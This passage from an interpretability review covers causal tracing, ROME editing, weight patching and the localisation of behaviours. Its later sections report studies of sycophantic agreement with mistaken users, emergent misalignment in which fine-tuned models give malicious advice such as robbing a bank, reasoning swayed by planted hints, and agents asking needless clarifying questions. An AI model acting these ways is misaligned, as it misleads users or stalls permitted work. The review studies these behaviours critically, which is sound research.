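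A kappa near zero doesn't prove that two circuits use different mechanisms either. Mahale's smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time. If "right" means ranking the correct name above the other one, that is about chance, and two circuits performing at chance aren't carrying out different IOI mechanisms. The largest circuits were right 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on the few borderline prompts they got wrong. The choice of ablation could affect which prompts those are, since it can change even a fixed circuit's score. Mahale varied the ablation and the sample of prompts between settings, and he doesn't report whether he held them constant for this comparison.

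A fairer test would use only circuits of similar size that do the task well, and run them on the same prompts with the same replacement activations. It would compare their logit differences prompt by prompt, because these still vary when both circuits give the right answer. Running one circuit twice with different replacement prompts would show how much agreement to expect from identical circuits.

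Two circuits can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, so the test also needs an intervention inside the circuits. For IOI, a researcher could reverse the position signal and keep the name signal, as Wang and colleagues did in the full model. If one circuit responded as the full model did and the other hardly changed, the two circuits would be using different information, even if they gave the same answers on ordinary prompts.

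To find out whether the model has two routes, the researcher could remove from the full model the edges found only in circuit A, then those found only in circuit B, then both sets. If the behaviour persists when either set is removed alone but not when both are, the two sets are backups for each other. If it persists in all three cases, the shared edges or others outside both circuits are enough to produce it. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that only ablating several circuits could show whether the model has independent routes. When they removed any one of their 75 circuits, accuracy fell to 0.44% or less, so none of the other circuits contained a complete route outside the removed one. Nobody has yet run this test on Mahale's IOI circuits, which overlap much less.

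## Whether the location tells you where to edit

Patching and ablation change a model for a single run. To correct a fault permanently, an engineer has to change the model's weights, and localisation seems the natural way to choose which ones. Researchers have studied this most closely for facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

### From tracing a fact to rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) located facts with causal tracing, the form of activation patching that corrupts a prompt with noise. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", causal tracing works as follows:

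1. Run the model on the prompt, store the residual-stream vector at every layer and token position, and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one stored vector and let the later layers continue from there.

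total effect = P_clean − P_noisy

indirect effect of one vector = P_restored − P_noisy

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of them. When Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately, in groups of neighbouring layers, the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers no longer had an effect if the MLPs above them were held at their noisy values, so those vectors seem to matter because later MLPs take them as input.

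Meng and colleagues inferred from this that MLPs in the middle layers take a representation of the subject as input and output information the model has learned about it, and that later attention layers copy that information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, changing the weights of a single MLP should be enough to rewrite a fact.

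Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second weight matrix W as a lookup table. The neurons' activations form a key *k*, and the MLP's output is the value W*k*. To make the model output Paris as the Space Needle's location, ROME takes three steps.

1. Average the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 random lead-ins. This gives the key *k**.
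2. Use gradient descent to find an output *v** that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that *k** now produces *v**:

W′ = W + (*v** − W*k**)(C⁻¹*k**)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹*k**)ᵀ*k**)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions keys usually take. If C were the identity matrix, the output for another key *k* would change by (*k** · *k*)/(*k** · *k**) times the change for *k**, so keys perpendicular to *k** would keep their old outputs. The factor C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect along directions that many other keys share.

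On 10,000 test questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did almost as well (99.6%), although its new answers carried over to only 47% of paraphrases. Getting a model to produce a new answer is therefore a weak test of whether an edit is in the right place.

### Testing the inference fact by fact

If facts are easiest to rewrite where the model stores them, a fact that traces strongly to layer 6 should be easier to edit there than one that doesn't. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took 652 facts that the model already completed correctly and edited each one separately at nine layers. They compared the tracing effect at each layer, measured by restoring five neighbouring MLPs, with

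rewrite score = (P_edited(new answer) − P_original(new answer)) / (1 − P_original(new answer))

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Regressions across all nine layers gave the following results.

| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
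| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, layer 28, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures at that layer. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues scored edits on paraphrases or on whether similar subjects kept their old answers. They also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%. Tracing helped most when the editing task resembled tracing itself, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

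Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. Many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. This fits part of Meng's conjecture. If any middle layer can hold any fact, tracing a particular fact can't identify one layer that is better for it than the rest. But the edits also worked well outside the middle layers, which the conjecture doesn't explain. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with pointing to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

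*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for exploring edits, includes an example that suggests what overriding looks like. GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and in the logit lens "South" becomes the top word at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. The new answer seems to bypass the route that produced the old one. Causal tracing had pointed to layer 7 for this fact, but editing there gave similar results to editing at layer 17.

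### Present, computed, changeable

A hypothetical model shows why these measurements disagree. At the last token of "Space Needle", the MLP in layer 10 detects the subject and adds 4 to the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris". Attention in layer 20 copies the result to the end of the prompt. No other layer affects this difference, and adding noise to the name reduces it to 0. The table shows what a researcher would find at that token.

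| Layer | Answer present in the vector? | Noisy run, whole vector restored | Noisy run, MLP output restored | Clean run, MLP edited to subtract 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| 10 | Yes | +4 | +4 | −4 |
| 15 | Yes | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| 25 | Yes | 0 | 0 | +4 |

Only layer 10 computes the answer. Restoring the whole vector works equally well at layer 5, which supplies the subject's identity, at layer 10, and at layer 15, which carries the finished answer. An edit also works at all three layers. At layer 25 the answer is still present, but changing it has no effect because attention has already copied it. Restoring one MLP at a time identifies layer 10, but restoring five neighbouring MLPs, as Hase and colleagues did, would give the same score to every group that includes layer 10.

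### Whether a successful edit proves the location

Researchers often support a localisation by editing the components they have named and showing that the behaviour changes as expected. In the invented model, that test would wrongly confirm layers 5 and 15. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that the test has the same weakness when applied to a real model.

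Wang and Veitch began with a published result on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to select the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. To each selected head's output, they added a multiple of the average difference between its outputs for true and false answers, and the model's answers became more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads improved truthfulness much more than editing the random sets, many of which had no noticeable effect.

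This comparison looks like strong evidence for the selected heads, but it isn't a fair one. The added vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe probably also received a poor vector. To separate the location from the quality of the edit, Wang and Veitch trained an edit for each set of heads. In each affected layer, the edit adds

(**a** · **o**) W**b**

to the residual stream. Here **o** contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, W is the matrix that converts them into a residual-stream vector, and **a** and **b** are learned. Setting **b** to zero for all other heads confines the edit to the chosen ones. The training raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones.

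With trained edits, editing a random set of heads often worked as well as editing the selected set, which worked about as well as editing every head. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of them was as effective as editing the whole model, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work, so success at one of them can't show that truthfulness is located there. The other 19 heads did worse, so the choice of location makes some difference.

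A single-head edit is also only partly local. Wang and Veitch restricted **b** but not **a**, so the edit can read from all 32 heads in its layer, and the chosen head limits only which vectors it can write. The edit could therefore write a useful vector through a head that has nothing to do with truth, much as an edit at layer 15 can change where the model says the Space Needle is. The selected heads kept a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch measured the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers instead of judging the answers the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that truthfulness has no location in the model.

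### How precisely tracing identifies a layer

An engineer who uses tracing to choose which layer to edit also needs it to give the same layer for the same fact, however the prompt is worded. When Benz and colleagues reworded prompts about the Eiffel Tower that GPT-2 XL completes with "Paris", the layer with the strongest effect changed.

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
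| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

For the Space Needle, tracing pointed to layer 18 with one wording and layer 14 with two others. Benz and colleagues present these as a few exploratory cases and note that the results mostly fell in the same region of the model. If the tracing effect is nearly flat across that region, a slight change in wording can move the maximum by several layers without any change in how the model recalls the fact. The trace could still suggest a range of layers to try, but it wouldn't justify choosing a single layer.

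Whether the range is right seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides, instead of always predicting the next word. In the paper's two main models, LLaDA and Dream, tracing again identified early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. Gradient-based scores and ablation agreed with the tracing results, with rank correlations across layers of at least 0.90.

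Park and Jo then edited facts in every group of four neighbouring layers, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several MLPs. The rank correlation between a group's average tracing effect and the success of edits there was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. In a smaller model, DiffuGPT-m, the tracing effect peaked at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded 62% of the time there, compared with 91% at the last token.

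The correlation of 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' findings, because they compared different facts at the same layer, while Park and Jo compared layers after averaging over facts. Tracing can identify a good region on average without showing which layer suits a particular fact. The groups of layers also overlap, so the correlations are based on fewer independent measurements than there are groups. Park and Jo chose the layers for their main experiments by trying the edits directly.

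An edit can fail even in a well-chosen layer. LLaDA fills in a long answer over several steps, but the original method optimised the edit only for when the whole answer is masked. With four-token answers, 39% of these edits succeeded. When Park and Jo also optimised for partly filled answers, using the same layers and number of optimisation steps, 73% succeeded.

### Finding the weights that create a signal

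*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) swaps weights instead of activations to distinguish components that create a signal from those that only pass it on. It uses a base model and a version of that model trained to follow instructions. It gives both the same input and copies one component's weights from the trained model into the base model.

Suppose training changed an early neuron so that it detects the instruction "write in capitals", and a later head, whose weights didn't change, copies the neuron's signal forward. The signal is 1 in the trained model and 0 in the base model.

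| Copied from the trained model | Neuron's output | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activation | 1 | 1 |
| Head's activation | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron's weights | 1 | 1 |
| Head's weights | 0 | 0 |

Copying either activation restores the signal at the head, but only the neuron's weights recreate it. Sun and colleagues measure the effect by how closely the base model's residual stream at a chosen layer aligns with a direction that represents the instruction:

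share recovered = (alignment after copying − alignment in base model) / (alignment in trained model − alignment in base model)

The tests covered six kinds of instruction, mainly on Llama-3.2-3B. For the instruction to answer in capitals, activation patching highlighted heads in the middle layers, while weight patching highlighted neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of the lost performance. Ablating the early neurons did more damage and restoring them recovered much more, as expected if the neurons create the signal and the heads pass it on.

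The weight-swapping method may favour neurons over attention heads, because it copies all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights. It leaves out the key and value weights because several heads share them in some models, so it could miss a change in what a head reads. It could also miss two components that have to change together, since swapping the weights of either one alone wouldn't recreate the signal. The method can only find differences between two models. If the base model already had most of the mechanism, those parts would score zero because their weights are the same in both.

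Testing every neuron with the exact method takes about 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient-based estimate took 28 seconds, but only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons were also in the exact method's top 1,000.

### When a localised edit beats ordinary training

Sun and colleagues look for the weights that training changed, but an engineer with a faulty model has to decide which weights to train next. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tests whether localisation helps with that decision. In its task, an AI agent receives a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now". The agent should act if only one draft fits and ask a question if several do. Four of the five models tested asked a needless question on 84 to 90% of the clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so on 36%.

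Zavattari and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model was about to ask a question. A rule-based program, standing in for a human supervisor, marked the needless questions and supplied the right action. Moving the activation along the best probe's direction, well past its usual value for acting, turned 72 to 100% of needless questions into actions. The researchers tested random directions at the same layer only with a milder shift, which changed none of the questions. The same milder shift along the learned direction changed 12 to 20% in four models and 75% in Phi-4.

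A second probe could detect whether the request was ambiguous. In four models, it showed that the model usually represented a clear request as clear even when it went on to ask a clarifying question. In the two models tested, moving the activation along the probe's direction had almost no effect on whether the model asked. Improving the model's representation of ambiguity would therefore be the wrong repair.

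Zavattari and colleagues then trained the models on the supervisor's corrections in two ways. One changed only a band of layers around the site where the direction had worked, and the other, ordinary imitation training, changed every layer. To pass, the trained model had to halve both the supervisor's interventions and a measure of its total workload, while losing at most 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and at most 5 points on a test of general ability.

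| Model | Needless questions changed by the direction | Band of layers: runs passed | All layers: runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A strong effect on activations didn't predict a good place to train. In Gemma, the localised edit removed every needless question, but it also stopped the model from asking when the request was ambiguous.

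Zavattari and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict which method would work better, and wrote down each prediction before seeing the result. Their first rule was that a localised edit should work if the direction for asking is nearly perpendicular to one for a general questioning style. This fitted the results on Qwen (cosine 0.12) and Gemma (0.52), but the edit failed all three times on OLMo-3 (0.07). Their second rule was that the edit would lose too many legitimate questions if the effective site lay near the middle of the model. On Phi-4, the edit should have passed under the first rule and lost too many questions under the second. In the first run it lost only 9 questions but reduced the workload by just 28%, so they rejected both rules and did not try a third.

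The evidence against the second rule is weaker than that suggests. In a later run on Phi-4 the edit lost 11 questions, as the second rule predicted, but in another it passed every test, as the first rule predicted. The results on Phi-4 varied too much between runs to show which rule was better.

The width of the band mattered too. Gemma didn't learn the corrections when only 3 layers were trained, and it learned never to ask when 8 to 12 were trained. With 18 of its 26 layers trained, it learned to ask only when necessary. Qwen learned this with 8 of its 36 layers trained, but not with 3. These comparisons varied the width of the band but not its position. Training 8 layers elsewhere in Qwen would show whether the edit succeeded because of its location or the number of layers it changed.

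## Sycophancy, misalignment and reasoning in larger models

Zavattari and colleagues studied a behaviour that is easy to score, because each reply is either an action or a question. Many behaviours that concern an auditor are harder to score, such as flattering a user, recommending a crime halfway through a list of tips, or letting a hint influence a long chain of reasoning.

### Scoring, damage and matched prompts

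Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured this by sampling 30 responses to each of eight open-ended questions and having a second model rate each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted a response as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They acknowledge criticism that this protocol is unrealistic and sensitive to the choice of thresholds, though in another study the same grading setup agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 93% of responses.

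A high misalignment score can also be a sign that fine-tuning has damaged the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless Python functions written by people. The model scored 2% for misalignment and 8% for incoherence. One response scored as misaligned advised a user to keep a neighbour off the lawn by urinating on it each morning "to assert dominance". Across their human-written datasets, misalignment and incoherence rose together, and misalignment was below 1% in models that stayed under a limit on incoherence.

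Interventions on activations cause similar trouble, because a small change early in a long response can alter everything after it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a reasoning model whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Removing a probe's direction from the model's activations changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, but removing a random direction also changed between 5 and 11 verdicts.

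Matched prompts are also harder to write. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied lying by comparing prompts that begin "You are a dishonest assistant" with prompts that begin "You are an honest assistant". Heads that respond to the word "dishonest" will stand out in this comparison whether or not they help the model lie.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Pandey studied sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief, in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey claims that a small set of attention heads carries a "this is wrong" signal both when a model judges a statement and when it answers a mistaken user. If so, a sycophantic model detects the error but agrees anyway.

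Pandey ranked each model's heads twice, using different trivia questions. The sycophancy prompts said "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?", with a wrong answer in one version and the right one in the other. The prompts for what Pandey calls factual lying asked whether a statement containing a wrong or right answer was true. A head's score is the length of the difference between its average outputs on the two versions:

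score = |W_O(v_wrong − v_right)|

Here v_wrong and v_right are the head's average value vectors at the last token, and W_O is its output matrix. For a model with *N* heads, Pandey compared the top √*N* heads from each ranking. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same.

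But both rankings contrast a wrong answer with a right one. The user asks for agreement in the same words in both versions of the sycophancy prompt, so the contrast doesn't isolate the pressure to agree. The overlap shows that the same heads respond to correctness in two kinds of prompt, which is a claim about what can be read from those heads. Pandey's own control fits this interpretation, since the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell to 5 of 15 when the second task no longer involved judging correctness.

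Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. However, agreement would also rise if zeroing made the model more likely to say "yes" in general, and Pandey doesn't report how often the altered model agreed with users who were right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 50% after zeroing, which is what guessing would give.

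As a control, Pandey zeroed random heads whose output matrices had the same norm as those of the shared heads. The table gives the change in the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing.

| Model | Shared heads zeroed | Norm-matched random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
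| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |

The shared heads clearly matter more than the random ones, except in Mistral-7B, where the two effects are close. But the two sets are only loosely matched, because heads with equally large output matrices can write vectors of very different lengths, and Pandey had picked the shared heads because what they write changes a lot. A bigger problem is that the direction of the effect varies between models. Zeroing the shared heads made most of the models agree more but lowered agreement in Qwen3-8B by 61 percentage points, so the heads don't play one consistent role.

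Pandey also had to change methods as the models grew. In three models of up to 8 billion parameters, Pandey patched every head separately and compared the top 15 heads for each task. The lists shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B, 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. This took too much computation for models with 32 billion parameters or more, so Pandey patched the shared heads as one group. In the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, restoring the group's clean activations recovered about 13% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, while restoring random heads recovered almost nothing or had a slightly negative effect. But replacing the group's activations with their means did not cause the expected damage.

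Pandey attributes this to redundancy, citing the Hydra effect. Redundancy should bring the effect close to zero, but in Llama-3.3-70B it was −20.1%, opposite to the predicted direction, compared with −3.4% for random heads. Ablating the shared heads together with their supposed backups would test the explanation. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised that model's agreement by 27 percentage points, but this is evidence about a direction, not about any particular head.

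The claim in the title needs evidence from cases where a model agreed with a mistake. Pandey used the logit lens to compare these with cases where it disagreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 and fell to 8.9 by the end of the network. Pandey interprets the peak as the model reaching the right answer before later layers override it. But if the model had registered the error equally well in both groups, the gap should have been small in the middle layers and widened afterwards. The peak fits the simpler explanation that the model agreed when its error signal was weak.

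Path patching gives the best evidence that models use these heads. In Phi-4, paths from the shared heads recovered 90 to 102% of the gap between clean and corrupted runs, while paths from other heads recovered almost none. This supports the claim that the shared heads pass on information about whether an answer is right, but it doesn't show that they, or any later component, override an error the model has registered.

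Pandey also found that the heads survived further training. Between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which share base weights, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. This is less surprising if the heads detect errors, since a model needs to detect a user's mistake to correct it.

### A persona among two million features

In the OpenAI study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance, and the model then gave malicious answers on other subjects. For instance, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers then used a four-step method to compare the model's internals before and after fine-tuning.

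1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model.
2. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
3. Take the top 1,000 and add each one's direction to the original model's activations at every token. Keep those that produce the most misalignment while no more than 10% of responses are incoherent.
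4. Subtract the same directions in the fine-tuned models, and check whether misalignment falls.

This left ten features. The one with the strongest effect, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreak prompts that give the model a persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The increase in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones they examined. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

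The team selected features using the same 44 prompts it used to measure the behaviour, which could have favoured features that happened to suit those prompts. As a partial check, the team repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100.

Several of the ten features concern sarcasm or satire, so steering could be changing the model's style more than its aims. To limit this, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI graded absurd and satirical answers as incoherent. They also compared the kinds of misbehaviour each feature produced. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour, so fine-tuning seems to change several things at once.

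This evidence shows that the feature can be read from the model's activations and that changing it affects behaviour. It is harder to tell whether the fine-tuned model uses the feature, because steering doesn't restore its ordinary value. Suppose the feature's average activation is 1 in the original model and 3 after fine-tuning. Subtracting 6 brings it to −3, which is lower than any value seen in either model, and the shift is three times as large as the one fine-tuning caused. Setting the activation back to 1 would be a more direct test, because any fall in misalignment would measure how much of the misalignment depends on the increase from 1 to 3.

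In a follow-up on four open models, Vetter and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. They read descriptions of the 200 features that had increased most in each field and picked 25 to 39 candidates per model that seemed related to misalignment. About a fifth of these produced misalignment when steered. The rank of a feature's increase did not predict how well steering worked, so the comparison identified candidates but could not rank them by importance.

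They also steered 50 random features per model, drawn from the same lists. The table gives the average rate of misaligned responses at each feature's best strength, with incoherence again limited to 10%.

| Model | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Steering the model along an arbitrary feature therefore almost never makes it coherently malicious. Steering with the most effective features, however, can cause more misalignment than fine-tuning does. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature that activates on requests for an "evil" assistant produced misalignment in 62% of responses, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. A larger effect from steering than from fine-tuning suggests that the intervention has gone beyond what fine-tuning did.

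Reversing the steering gave mixed results. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, subtracting the feature that had induced the most misalignment failed to realign the fine-tuned models across fields. Misalignment also fell when Vetter and colleagues strengthened features that fine-tuning had suppressed. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25% in the model trained on bad medical advice. A lack of polite hedging is an implausible source of misalignment, so reducing misalignment by steering a feature, including the toxic persona feature, is weak evidence that the feature is its source.

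### Seven attempts to locate the effect of a hint

Li and colleagues tried to find where a misleading hint acts in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They used 398 multiple-choice questions and added a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the hint but chose the professor's answer with it.

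For each case, they patched activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. They measured the effect by R, the same recovered fraction as in the IOI patching example, clipped to the range 0 to 1. Here the logit difference *m* is the logit of the right answer minus that of the hinted one. They compared the average R between cases where the hint had changed the answer and control cases where it had not. A site that specifically carries the hint's influence should have a higher average R in the changed cases.

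They ran seven tests. The first compared changed cases with controls matched by question and subject. The second checked whether the position of the hinted option explained the result, and the third repeated that check after the reasoning. The fourth chose candidate layers using other cases. The fifth scanned six layers at each of the last 24 token positions, using 33 changed cases and 33 controls. The sixth patched the best sites from the scan together, and the seventh tested whether sites chosen on some cases also worked on others.

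The scan gave a positive difference, but both follow-up tests gave a negative one, so the scan's result did not hold up. With 6 × 24 = 144 sites to choose from, some would look good by chance. If R had a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups and no site had a real effect, the best of 144 independent sites would still show a difference of about 0.26. Neighbouring sites are not independent, so the expected figure is somewhat smaller.

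The hint could still have a specific location despite the negative results. One problem, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the denominator of R (the gap in *m* between the two unpatched runs) differs between the groups. Two invented cases show how this can affect R.

| Case | m without the hint | m with the hint | m after patching | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | +3 | −2 | +1 | 0.6 |
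| Answer unchanged | +3 | +2.5 | +3.2 | 1 (cut from 1.4) |

The patch changed *m* by 3 in the first case and reversed the answer. It changed *m* by only 0.7 in the second case, yet the second case gets the higher score. Comparing the raw changes in *m* would avoid this.

The comparison could also miss a site that matters to the behaviour but processes the hint in the same way in both groups. This could happen if the model resists the hint in the control cases only because it is surer of the right answer.

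The scan may also have started too late. It covered the last 24 positions before the answer, after the model had finished reasoning. By then, the hint may already have changed what the model wrote. Activations near the end would reflect the conclusion of that reasoning, and the site where the hint first had an effect could be hundreds of tokens earlier.

This study shows that the hint changes the answer, but it doesn't establish any of the three claims for a particular component. Of the traces selected for analysis, 73% mention the professor, but this doesn't show how the hint acted. Li and colleagues note that they did not test whether the final answer depends on the written reasoning. One test would be to keep the hint in the prompt but replace the model's reasoning with the text it wrote without the hint. If the right answer returned, the search should move to the point where the two texts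 first diverge. The scan also needs a positive control, such as a behaviour that other methods have already located in this model, to show that it can find a site when there is one.
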